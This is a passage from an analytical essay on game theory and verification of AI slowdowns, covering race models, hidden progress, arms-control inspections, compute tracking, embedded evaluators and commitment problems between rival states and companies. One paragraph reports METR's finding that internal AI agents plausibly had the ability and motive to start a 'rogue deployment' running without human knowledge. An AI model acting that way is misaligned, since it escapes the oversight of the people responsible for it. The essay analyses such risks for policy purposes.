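| 1 unit | 12.2% | 11.1% | They race forever |
| Half a unit | 18.5% | 7.9% | Stopping first can pay |

At these odds, better monitoring does harm when it raises $\omega$ past about 0.43 (an average lag of 2.3 units), because the firms can no longer rely on stopping together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when $\omega$ reaches about 1.79 (an average lag of 0.56 units). Between those two values, willing firms race forever in every equilibrium, although they would have had a chance to stop if news were either slower or faster.

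When the lag is long enough that stopping together takes less trust than stopping first, there are three zones of trust. In the low zone, every equilibrium is an endless race. In the middle zone, willing firms may either stop at once or race forever, depending on what they expect. In the high zone, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival seems too likely to hold out. The probability that two willing firms race forever is therefore at most the square of a ratio, the odds needed for stopping first divided by the actual odds. Even with instant news, stopping first needs odds of about 0.049, so at odds of 0.09 the limit is still 30%. Monitoring cannot make up for every shortage of trust, because it shows whether a rival has stopped but not whether one that is still racing ever will.

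The required levels of trust are so low only because the example makes a joint stop so valuable. The harm from faster news also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A company that pauses a training run can restart it, so it risks less by going first. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so could support earlier stopping but could also sustain longer races. Installing a better monitor to support a planned joint pause may lead each side to wait to see what the monitor shows. A series of small steps would give them less reason to wait than one large step.

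### Progress hidden until release

AI companies can also cheat by advancing in private, since a rival may learn what a model can do only when it is released. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, includes a fixed lag $L$ between developing a capability and releasing it. The safety threshold moves at a fraction $g$ of racing speed. If one firm secretly races while the other keeps to the threshold, the first gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before the other finds out. For example, if the threshold moves at half of racing speed, a one-year lag gives the cheating firm a lead equal to half a year of racing. The other firm can then race too, but only at the same speed, so it never catches up.

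Whether this temptation destroys pacing depends on the hazard. If the hazard is below the model's lower cutoff, pacing cannot last however short the lag, because the firms would rather race even if they could see everything. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, it can last however long the lag, because the extra danger from racing would outweigh a firm's gain even if its rival never noticed.

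The next table gives the maximum lag for the figures that put the cutoffs at 5% and 10% a year. It assumes a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate of 3, with time measured in decades.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | None |
| 6% | 10½ months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3½ years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

A small change in the danger can matter more than a large improvement in monitoring. At a danger of 6%, firms whose models stay secret for a year cannot sustain pacing, but at 7% they can. The limits also depend on how fast the industry moves. If a unit of time were two years instead of a decade, the same firms would grow five times as fast and face five times the yearly hazard. Each limit would then be a fifth as long, so the limit of 10½ months would become about two months.

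In this version of the model, all rivals racing is also an equilibrium, however long or short the lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

The model probably makes secrecy look safer than it is, because in it an unreleased AI system neither earns anything nor adds to the danger. Real companies use unreleased systems to write code and do research, so a hidden lead could grow. The danger can also come before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Rivals who learn what a system can do only when it is released could therefore be too late to respond to either the lead or the danger.

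### When inspection reveals too much

Inspections could expose hidden progress, but states seldom allow them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections thorough enough to verify an arms agreement may also reveal enough for the inspecting state to win a war. Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms agreements are rare, because a state can open its territory to prove that it is not building weapons.

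In the model, one state may arm and the other decides whether to make a deal with it. The deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming, and it must not give the monitoring state such a military advantage that this state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If deterring secret arming takes more openness than the second requirement allows, no deal is possible.

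The first requirement calls for more monitoring when cheating could succeed sooner. Suppose a deal creates 20 in benefits that the arming state would lose if caught. A secret programme costs 1 a month, and new weapons would be worth 60 more to it than being caught. Ignoring discounting, if the programme has a 10% chance of success each month, the other state needs only a 17% chance of detecting it that month to deter cheating. If the chance of success is 30%, it needs a 79% chance. A technology that advances quickly therefore needs more intrusive inspection, which is also more likely to expose secrets.

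Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as one of their cases. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

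On this account, Iraq kept information private partly because of a commitment problem. It might have revealed the truth if the United States could have credibly promised to use the information only to check for weapons. Better inspectors would not have helped, because Iraq would have feared them more if they could see more.

Some scholars doubt that any inspection could have proved that Iraq had no hidden programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site, and point out that American investigators settled the question after the invasion. Their findings show that the facts were discoverable. But those investigators worked in an occupied country, so their success is weaker evidence that inspectors could have discovered the facts while Saddam's government was still hiding things.

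A narrower inspection can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The two sides later banned land-based intermediate-range missiles under a treaty with more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles made there. Between the world wars, naval powers limited their battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could soon make bombers.

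The cases that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They show that the conflict between transparency and security blocked some possible agreements, but not that it caused all of this spending. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to agree. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

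AI resembles aircraft more than battleships because its hardware has more than one use. The same chips can serve customers or train a new model, so outsiders need to know what the chips are running as well as how many there are. Inspections could also expose an AI project's secrets, which lie in the things an inspector would want to examine. An inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would have the model itself, whereas a missile inspector who learned how a warhead works would still not have a warhead.

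### What outsiders can check in 2026

Computing capacity is the easiest thing to check, because large data centres are visible from space and a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose finding existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity use and whistleblowers, and tracking new ones from the factory. They would ban groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys such methods but considers only whether they are technically feasible. It does not cover legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, or consumer graphics cards.

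A capacity limit gives inspectors more time to find a hidden cluster before it completes a banned training run. The same proposal would ban training a model with more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. At roughly $10^{15}$ useful operations per second for each chip, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that total, while 1,600 would need about a week. Inspectors could therefore take a year to find a hidden cluster of 16 chips, but a month would be too long for a cluster of 1,600.

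Training runs are harder to check than chips. Inspectors would first have to tell training from inference, the running of a finished model. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually do this, but these still have to be developed, and until then inspectors would need continuing physical access. A less intrusive approach is to record the data passing between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this without the two sides having to trust the same processors. Inspectors would still have to check the recorded evidence against the owner's claims about how the cluster is used, and the method cannot find undeclared clusters.

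Outsiders depend almost entirely on companies' cooperation to assess their internal models. A satellite cannot show whether a finished model is twice as capable as the last one. The METR assessment shows that companies can let outsiders examine their most capable unreleased models, but all four participants were American and had volunteered.

Algorithmic progress is the hardest to see. A better training method lets a developer build a stronger model with the same chips, so counting computing power alone would not reveal it. Scher and colleagues therefore want legal limits on some AI research too. Researchers can work out an idea without a large data centre, though testing it usually takes some computing power. Checking compliance with these limits would mean monitoring researchers and their work, which is more intrusive than counting chips and more likely to expose a developer's secrets.

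Anyone offering a tool to verify a slowdown should therefore have to specify which kind of progress it would detect. A perfect count of a rival's chips would show how much computing power the rival had, but not whether the rival had found a way to train better models with them. Scher and colleagues believe their whole package would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that it risks leaking sensitive information and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

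### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally. It also argues that safety depends on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Testing the final version cannot show, for example, whether the company monitored everything the model did before release.

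Embedded evaluators have the employee-like access that Amodei proposed, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun giving this access to a METR team. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions without disclosing all of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

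This arrangement resembles one remedy Coe and Vaynman suggest, a third party that sees everything but reveals only whether the rules are being kept. The third party could be an agency or, in some proposals, an AI system. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides believe the third party is impartial and neither side can infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. That removes one reason for bias, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may still hesitate to accuse it.

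Fudenberg and Koh give embedded evaluators as an example of how a firm could shorten the lag between internal progress and public knowledge. But evaluators working inside a firm shorten the lag for rivals only if they reveal something about the pace of development, and so far they have focused mainly on danger. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should test specific safety claims made by the developer and report publicly on whether those claims hold. Evaluators could test claims about pace in the same way. For example, a company could claim that it had begun no training run above an agreed size since a certain date, and the evaluator could confirm or deny this without revealing how the company trains its models.

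Such a statement would also have to come quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks to 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May. If a company had broken an agreement on the first day of that period, its rivals would have learned of it from the report three months later. The report was a pilot covering four companies and a difficult subject, so it is weak evidence of how quickly evaluators could give a simple yes or no. Still, anyone who wants evaluators to support a slowdown should ask for short, frequent statements as well as full reports.

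Readers also need to know whether redactions have made a report misleading. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This lets a company protect its secrets while giving rivals some assurance that it has not removed important evidence, though the rivals still have to trust METR's judgement about what was important.

Some evaluators will have better access than others. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors fall short of the employee-level access the company's head had promised. These differences matter because a company is unlikely to keep to a slowdown for long if its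 own evaluator can see every training run and its rival's evaluator cannot.

### Is the lag short enough?

Whether detection comes in time depends on how long it takes and how much advantage a developer could gain by cheating in the meantime. The detection lag should include the time the rival needs to respond, since a company that has paused may need weeks to restart a large training run after it discovers the cheating. The advantage should include any lead that remains after the response. In the payoff table with a 10% chance of disaster, cheating was worthwhile only if more than 52% of the remaining payoffs came before the response. If an early lead let the cheat keep earning 9 instead of 7.2 after its rival began to race, that threshold would fall to 28%.

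Suppose two companies agree to slow AI development, and each could hide a faster training run for six months. If a six-month lead would only win a company a few extra customers for a while, the threat of renewed racing may be enough to deter cheating. If the lead would let a company automate its research and pull further ahead every month, even a few weeks' delay in detection could be too long. In that case, a tool that cut the delay from six months to three would achieve little, but one that cut it to a few days might save the agreement.

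A developer that would keep to a slower pace even if nobody were watching does not need a monitor to keep it honest, though its rival may need one to believe that it has slowed down. No monitor will restrain a developer that would race even if its rivals noticed at once.

Whether a slowdown can be seen in time may depend on who the rivals are. Two American companies could admit the same evaluator and learn within days if either broke an agreement to slow down. The American and Chinese governments have satellites that can reveal a new data centre long before it opens, but a faster training run inside an existing one could go unnoticed until the model appeared.

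## When promises cannot bind or the prize cannot be divided

Detecting a broken promise helps only if the injured party can still respond. Two companies that can match each other's speed can each threaten to race again if the other breaks a promise. If one of them will soon be far stronger, the other may learn of a breach the same day and still be unable to respond, so faster detection does not solve this kind of commitment problem.

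Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studied such cases by assuming that both sides have complete information. One reason he thought theories of war relied too heavily on missing information was the length of civil wars. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do and how determined it is, yet they go on fighting.

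His other reason was the Second World War. Britain spent much of the 1930s unsure what Hitler wanted, and made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy him. On Powell's reading, war came when Britain had become fairly confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede. Perfect intelligence in 1936 about Hitler's aims might have led Britain to arm or fight sooner, but would not have produced a deal.

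### An example with nothing hidden

Suppose A and B have to divide a prize of 100 today and another prize of 100 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both prizes and each side loses 20. B would win today with probability 0.7. A is growing, so by tomorrow B's chance will be only 0.1. Both sides know all this.

Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to B and 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 to A. Any division that gives B between 120 and 160 of the 200 is therefore better for both than fighting.

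Tomorrow, however, fighting over the second prize would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to B, so if A makes the final offer, it can offer nothing and B will accept. To keep the peace today, A can give B at most the whole of today's prize, which is worth 100 to B. B expects 120 from fighting today, so it fights.

A would promise to give B another 20 tomorrow, since A would then end up with 80 instead of 40. But when tomorrow comes, A saves 20 by breaking the promise and loses nothing. This is true even if A is sincere today and B knows it.

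Fearon noticed that B cannot bind itself either. If B could commit to fighting tomorrow unless it received 20, A would agree, because keeping 80 is better than fighting for an expected 70. But A ignores the threat because it knows B would be worse off carrying it out.

Fearon also pointed out that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to do so anyway, so the promise was hardly worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

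### How large a shift a deal can survive

Powell derived a condition under which peace fails however the parties bargain. Let $V$ be the total value they have to divide, $M_A$ and $M_B$ what each could secure by fighting now, $M_A'$ what A could secure by fighting in the next period, and $\delta$ the weight they put on that period. Peace is impossible if

$$\delta M_A' - M_A > V - (M_A + M_B)$$

The left side is how much A's position improves by waiting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each party receives as much as it could get by fighting.

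In the example, $\delta$ is 1. A can secure 40 by fighting today and 70 by fighting tomorrow. This gain of 30 is smaller than the surplus of 200 − 160 = 40, so Powell's condition does not hold. The deal fails only because A makes the final offer tomorrow. If B made it instead, B could leave A with 70 and keep 30, so peace would be worth up to 130 to B. The next table shows how this depends on the cost of fighting.

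| Cost of fighting to each side | B's value from fighting today | Most B can get from peace if A makes the final offer | Most B can get from peace if B makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | 100 | 120 |
| 20 | 120 | 100 | 130 |
| 45 | 95 | 100 | 155 |

When fighting costs less than 15, B fights no matter who makes the final offer. When it costs more than 40, B prefers peace even though A will give it nothing tomorrow. In between, the result depends on who makes the final offer, so a rule that gave the final offer to the weaker party could keep the peace. But A would have to respect that rule tomorrow, when A would gain by ignoring it.

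The size of the shift matters too. With a cost of 20 and A making the final offer, peace holds if B's chance of winning tomorrow is at least 0.4. B would accept a fall from 0.7 to 0.4, but not to 0.1. A measure that slows the shift can therefore save an agreement without making anyone more trustworthy.

Powell describes another way fully informed states can end up fighting. Arming indefinitely to deter a rival is expensive, and a state may decide that trying to remove the threat would cost less. An AI race could create the same temptation, because a government that expects to spend enormous sums every year just to keep up might prefer one risky attempt to end the race.

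### A lead that grows by itself

AI might produce an unusually large and rapid shift in power because AI systems can help build their successors. If a better system speeds up work on the next one, a lead of a few months could become permanent. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback may already be visible in the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering.

Companies can face the problem without any fighting. Suppose company B is ahead today, but company A has far more chips arriving next year. B could rush now, and test less, to win customers and talent while it still can. Both would be better off if B slowed down and A later shared some of its gains. But without an enforceable contract, B has no reason to expect A to share, so it rushes.

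Between states, the result could be war. Oscar Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* that a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that the rest of the world could no longer constrain it. Other countries would therefore have a self-interested reason to attack before it gained that advantage. Delaney argues that if the rival could guarantee that it would share the resulting wealth and leave other countries alone, they would much prefer to let it develop superintelligence than risk a nuclear war.

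One reader of the essay, who had spent some time on the question, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, because it is very hard to reliably undermine an enemy's ability to retaliate. Another doubted that governments would feel so threatened, and expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product. To adversaries, its military use might look more like the gradual adoption of computers than the arrival of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues add that spies might soon steal whatever gave the leader its edge.

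This disagreement can decide whether there is a commitment problem. Suppose A gains a decisive advantage with probability $d$, in which case B gets nothing tomorrow. Otherwise the balance stays where it is, and B can expect 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50. Peace is worth up to $100 + 50(1-d)$ to B, which is more than the 120 from fighting as long as $d$ is below 60%. It is worth up to 145 at the sceptical reader's 10% and 125 at 50%, but only 115 at 70%.

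Evidence could therefore remove this commitment problem or create it. Convincing evidence that submarines will stay hidden from any AI would make B more willing to wait, while convincing evidence that an AI will find them would give B a reason to attack. But if a war would do more than 40 in damage to each side, B keeps the peace even when it is certain that A will dominate, and a war between nuclear powers could easily be that bad.

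*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China would do better to cooperate on superintelligence than to race for it. The main reason to race is the prospect of a decisive military advantage, but if superintelligence would bring one, a race could also provoke a war between the two countries. In the worked example, B attacks even though both sides would be better off with a deal, so a government convinced by the paper's argument would still have to find a way to make a deal hold.

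Domestic politics makes that harder. The paper argues that a system powerful enough to give a state an international advantage would also give the people controlling it unprecedented power at home. A foreign government would then have to consider who will be in charge when the promise must be kept, and whether they will feel bound by what an elected government signed.

### Striking or sprinting first

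A party may also break a deal because the first to move gains an advantage. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to walk away. The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in other repeated games, but it does not help here because whoever is shot cannot retaliate.

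Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting costs each of them 10. If A wins 65% of the time when it attacks first and 55% of the time when B does, A needs at least 55 to stay peaceful, and B will let it have up to 65. If surprise matters more and those chances are 75% and 45%, A needs at least 65 but B will let it have no more than 55, so no division keeps both from attacking. In general, a peaceful division is impossible when the advantage of attacking first, measured as the gap between A's two chances of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, is larger than the two sides' combined costs.

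Powell treats this as another case of shifting power. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) summarise his argument, a party that holds back gives its opponent the advantage, so waiting has the same effect as a large, rapid loss of strength.

Fearon doubted that such an extreme case has started many wars. European leaders in July 1914 overestimated the benefits of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then, and concern about a first strike became important only late in the crisis. He thought a first-strike advantage usually contributes to war by narrowing the bargaining range, which makes every other obstacle to a settlement harder to overcome.

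For AI developers, the equivalent of a first strike is breaking an agreement to sprint ahead. If a month's head start mattered little, each developer could safely wait to see whether the other kept its word. But if that lead would compound, it would be safest to break the agreement before the other side did. Rendall and colleagues point out that fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fears were unjustified. If developers similarly overestimated the value of a head start, a tool that showed how little it was worth could help.

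### Shifting power in the laboratory

These ideas are hard to test on real wars, partly because nobody can measure how much leaders care about the future. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley therefore turned Fearon's model into a game for students. In each round, player A proposed how to divide a resource worth one point, and player B could accept or reject. If B rejected, both lost 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the resource for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% in every later round, and both players knew these odds.

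Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each round, setting it at 30% for 36 students and 70% for another 36. Each student played every other member of a group of 12, then repeated the series, and earned a dollar a point for one of the two series.

When the game is likely to continue, B has a lot to lose from A's growing strength. At a 70% chance of continuing, B should reject any first offer, because rejecting is worth about 2.13 points to B and accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if A offers everything. At a 30% chance, rejecting is worth 0.80, and B should accept any offer of about 0.73 or more.

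The students' behavior shifted in the predicted direction but did not come very close to the prediction. The table shows the share of first offers that B rejected in the second series, when the students had more experience.

| First offers | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 63% |
| Half the resource or more | 45% | 61% |
| 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% |

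The difference across all offers could easily be due to chance, but the difference among generous offers is much harder to explain that way. In theory, the last row should have been close to 0% and 100%. Some of the rejections in the 30% game happened because A often offered too little. The average offer in the second series was 0.63, well short of 0.73.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, parties who expect to deal with each other for longer can cooperate more easily, because cheating puts more future cooperation at risk. But when one party is about to become stronger, a longer future gives the other more reason to fight now. Reminding two rivals that they will have to live together for decades could therefore ease a race that resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma but intensify one driven by an expected shift in power.

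Tingley did not test whether an enforcer would have fixed the problem or whether talking would have helped, though he suggested both for later work. The stakes were also small, with students taking home an average of $17 in the 30% game and $24 in the 70% game, including $10 for turning up.

### Can the parties divide the prize?

A race could also continue because nobody can see how to share what the winner gets. Fearon gave examples of princes and governments dividing stakes that were hard to split. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Even rival candidates for the Spanish throne could in principle have taken turns, but nobody seems to have suggested it because it would have broken too many conventions. Nationalism later made territory harder to trade too.

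Powell saw indivisible stakes as a commitment problem because drawing lots is always better for both sides than fighting at the same odds. He compared the draw to arbitration between two firms in a contract dispute. If arbitration gives each firm roughly the same chance of winning as a trial, both save money by choosing it, but only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

Whoever lost the draw would still have a reason to fight. In the first example of a disputed prize, fighting was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, while accepting a loss in the draw would leave either of them with nothing. Both know this before they draw.

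In some ways, advanced AI is easier to divide than a throne. A company can sell shares in its profits, and a government can give another country access to a model without losing the model. Military dominance is harder to share. Rendall and colleagues think that at most one country could win a race to superintelligence, and they quote Donald Trump, who claimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

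Whether companies race can depend on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Suppose two companies are equally likely to finish first, a company that sprints alone raises its chance to 80%, and sprinting costs 10. If first place is worth 100 and second place nothing, sprinting alone adds 30 to a company's average winnings, and failing to match a rival's sprint reduces them by 30. Both amounts exceed the cost, so both companies sprint, and each ends up with an average of 40 instead of 50. If first place is worth 60 and second place 40, the same improvement in a company's chances is worth only 6, which is less than the cost, so neither sprints. On these figures, sprinting is worth the cost only if the gap between first and second place is more than about 33.

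How much more first place is worth than second is partly a question of fact. Researchers can measure how long followers have taken to match a leader's best model, how readily customers switch, and whether other countries could counter a new military use. Evidence that second place is worth nearly as much as first could end a race driven by the opposite belief. But records of past races would be a poor guide if AI began to improve itself, because followers might then stop catching up.

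The way people talk about a prize can also make it seem indivisible. Powell cites work by Stacie Goddard, who argues that whether territory appears divisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it, and by Ron Hassner, who found that people increasingly see disputed land as indivisible as the dispute goes on. Politicians who have spent years describing AI as a race with one finish line may find it hard to accept a share later, even if the economics would allow one.

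### What could make a promise hold

The most direct solution is an outside enforcer. In the worked example, a court that could fine A more than 20 for withholding tomorrow's payment would be enough. If the court caught only half of all breaches, the fine would have to be more than 40. Two companies in the same country could in principle have such a court, but states have little more than each other's disapproval. Delaney thinks the loss of trade and military cooperation only slightly deters countries from breaking treaties.

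A decisive advantage would remove even that check, since its owner could ignore any penalty. An enforcer would therefore have to act while the lead was still small. It might stop a forbidden training run before it finished, but it would need to know that the run had begun. Between companies, paying in advance is sometimes simpler. If A can borrow against tomorrow's prize, it can pay B 120 today and promise B nothing, though the lender will then need a court to enforce repayment. Money paid in advance will not reassure a government worried about its survival.

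A rising state can also share the source of its strength instead of promising not to use it. Fearon observed that such a state may gain by giving away some of its new power, because that can prevent an attack. Under the old European practice of compensation, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. If A gave B enough chips to keep B's chance of winning tomorrow at 40%, B would accept peace without having to trust A. Joint ownership of a single AI project could have the same effect.

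But the transfer can create a new threat. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed that he would use the improved position to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A joint AI project has a similar weakness, because the host country could seize the data centre. Fearon argued that parties to a territorial dispute can avoid this trap if they can adjust the balance in small enough steps. A country can hand over a thousand chips and wait before sending more, but one copy of a model's weights gives away the whole model. Each side also has to know how much strength a transfer provides, which is much harder to judge with AI than with islands.

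Benefit-sharing leaves the power with the winner and divides the proceeds. One objection is that it relies on a promise to share later, the kind of promise that failed in the worked example. Supporters can reply that superintelligence would create so much wealth that the winner would hardly notice the cost of sharing, but a larger future prize also gives B more reason to fight today. If tomorrow's prize is 1,000 instead of 100, fighting today is worth 0.7 × 1,100 − 20 = 750 to B, while peace is worth at most 180 if A makes the final offer tomorrow.

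The reply works better if B cares mainly about being comfortable and safe, because a country content with 100 out of 1,000 is easier to satisfy than one that cares about its relative power. In either case, each side should hand over claims that are hard to cancel, such as shares held abroad, before anyone knows who will win. The holders of those claims would need honest accounts to tell whether they were receiving their share.

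A winner might also use the technology to bind itself. Delaney suggests that a superintelligence could be built to refuse to help its own country disempower others, and Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments. But the owner could retrain the system, so other countries would have to be able to check which model was running, what it would refuse to do, and whether anyone had changed it. Delaney also hopes for better lie detection, but that addresses insincerity, and a leader can sincerely intend to share power today and still have strong reasons not to in five years.

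Such safeguards might help even if they are imperfect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive advantage. Convincing them would be very hard if they were already confident that it would gain that advantage and want to use it. The paper considers it more realistic that they would be unsure, and argues that restraint mechanisms might then keep them from becoming afraid enough to attack.

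The worked example shows why partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose B thinks A is 80% likely to gain a decisive advantage. That is above the 60% limit, so B attacks. If B also thinks there is a 30% chance that A's safeguards would hold, and that A would then treat B as though the balance had not changed, the chance of domination falls to 56% and B does not attack. If B were 95% sure of A's advantage, it would need about 37% confidence in the safeguards to refrain from attacking.

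Threats of sabotage work in the opposite way, by preventing the shift in power. According to Delaney, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, makes essentially the same argument about pre-emptive war. The paper proposes using the danger as a deterrent. Each state would know that its rivals would respond to a bid for dominance by sabotaging its AI projects, through cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks.

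B's threat to sabotage A's sprint is more credible than its earlier threat to fight tomorrow, because B gains nothing by fighting once A is stronger. Successful sabotage would preserve B's 70% chance of winning, and therefore an expected 50 tomorrow instead of nothing, so B has a reason to carry out the threat. Sabotage doesn't have to succeed every time. If a successful sprint would gain A 50 and a sabotaged one would lose it 30, A is deterred when more than 62.5% of sprints would fail.

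The main objection is the risk of escalation. A might treat sabotage as an act of war, or start burying and guarding its data centres, which would tempt B to attack before they were out of reach. Defenders of the idea can reply that limited sabotage is still far less destructive than a war, and that a state that understands the threat has little reason to provoke it. That reply depends heavily on information. If sabotage and the likely retaliation would do B 25 units of harm, and stopping a real sprint is worth 50 units, B should act only when it is more than 50% sure that the sprint is real. Poor intelligence could lead it to ignore a real sprint or attack an ordinary data centre. The two sides must also agree on what counts as a sprint, because otherwise A would not know what to avoid.

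### Would they sign if somebody enforced it?

Parties have a commitment problem if they would sign an agreement backed by a reliable enforcer but refuse to sign it without one. Information can solve the problem if they would sign with only a perfect monitor that has no power to punish anyone, but not if they would still refuse.

| Reliable enforcer | Perfect monitor, no enforcer | Neither | What is probably blocking the deal |
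|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Sign | Sign | Something other than the fear of broken promises, such as the lack of a concrete proposal |
| Sign | Sign | Refuse | Slow or unreliable detection |
| Sign | Refuse | Refuse | Promises that a later shift in power, or an immediate gain from racing, would break |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | The terms, the parties' beliefs about the danger or their strength, or a preference for racing |

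In the worked example, A and B belong in the third row. They already know everything a monitor could tell them, and that knowledge is why B attacks. Amodei said at Davos that an enforceable pause would be very hard to get. His answer fits the second or third row, depending on whether he would accept a pause that others could monitor but not enforce.

Parties can easily answer such questions falsely, so it is worth checking what they are willing to give up. This matters most for the party that expects to grow stronger. If that party really wants a deal and lacks only a way to make its promises credible, it should welcome limits on its future freedom, such as foreign inspectors with the right to halt its training runs or an irreversible transfer of chips. A government that calls for a binding treaty but rejects every clause that would bind it probably expects to do better by racing.

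To test whether indivisibility prevents a deal, suppose an enforcer could guarantee any division of the prize, including a payment to the loser or the result of a lottery. A party that would accept one of these deals was worried about enforcement. A party that would refuse them all, even a lottery with better odds than its chances in the race, may be overestimating those chances, which evidence could correct. Or it may care about something that no payment can replace, such as never having to live under a rival's power.

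## Which cause each proposed AI tool acts on

Once someone has found the binding cause of a race, they can ask which AI tool, if any, would remove it. Forethought has published a long list of candidate tools and argues for building them soon.

### The case for building the tools

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt of Forethought made that case in March 2025. They expect the market to produce most useful AI applications eventually, so no funder could bring an important one forward by decades. But even a few months could matter if a tool for handling a risk then arrives before the AI capability that creates it. Supporters can also build a helpful tool without anyone's permission, while delaying a dangerous technology may require everybody's agreement. They suggested that around 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

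Rivals may not need to agree before a tool is built, but they often have to agree before it can be used. A forecaster can publish an estimate whether or not the competing companies want one, but a mediator or an inspector can do nothing until the rivals let it in. A rival that gains from secrecy may refuse.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* argues that competition will probably drive developers to race unless they coordinate better, and that better coordination would make them much more likely to be able to choose caution. This assumes that caution is best for the developers as a group. Two firms that both prefer racing, as they do at the lower hazards in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would have no reason to use a better bargaining tool to slow down. They might use it to cooperate at everyone else's expense. Forethought warns that such tools could help AI companies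 collude or help a small group plot a coup.

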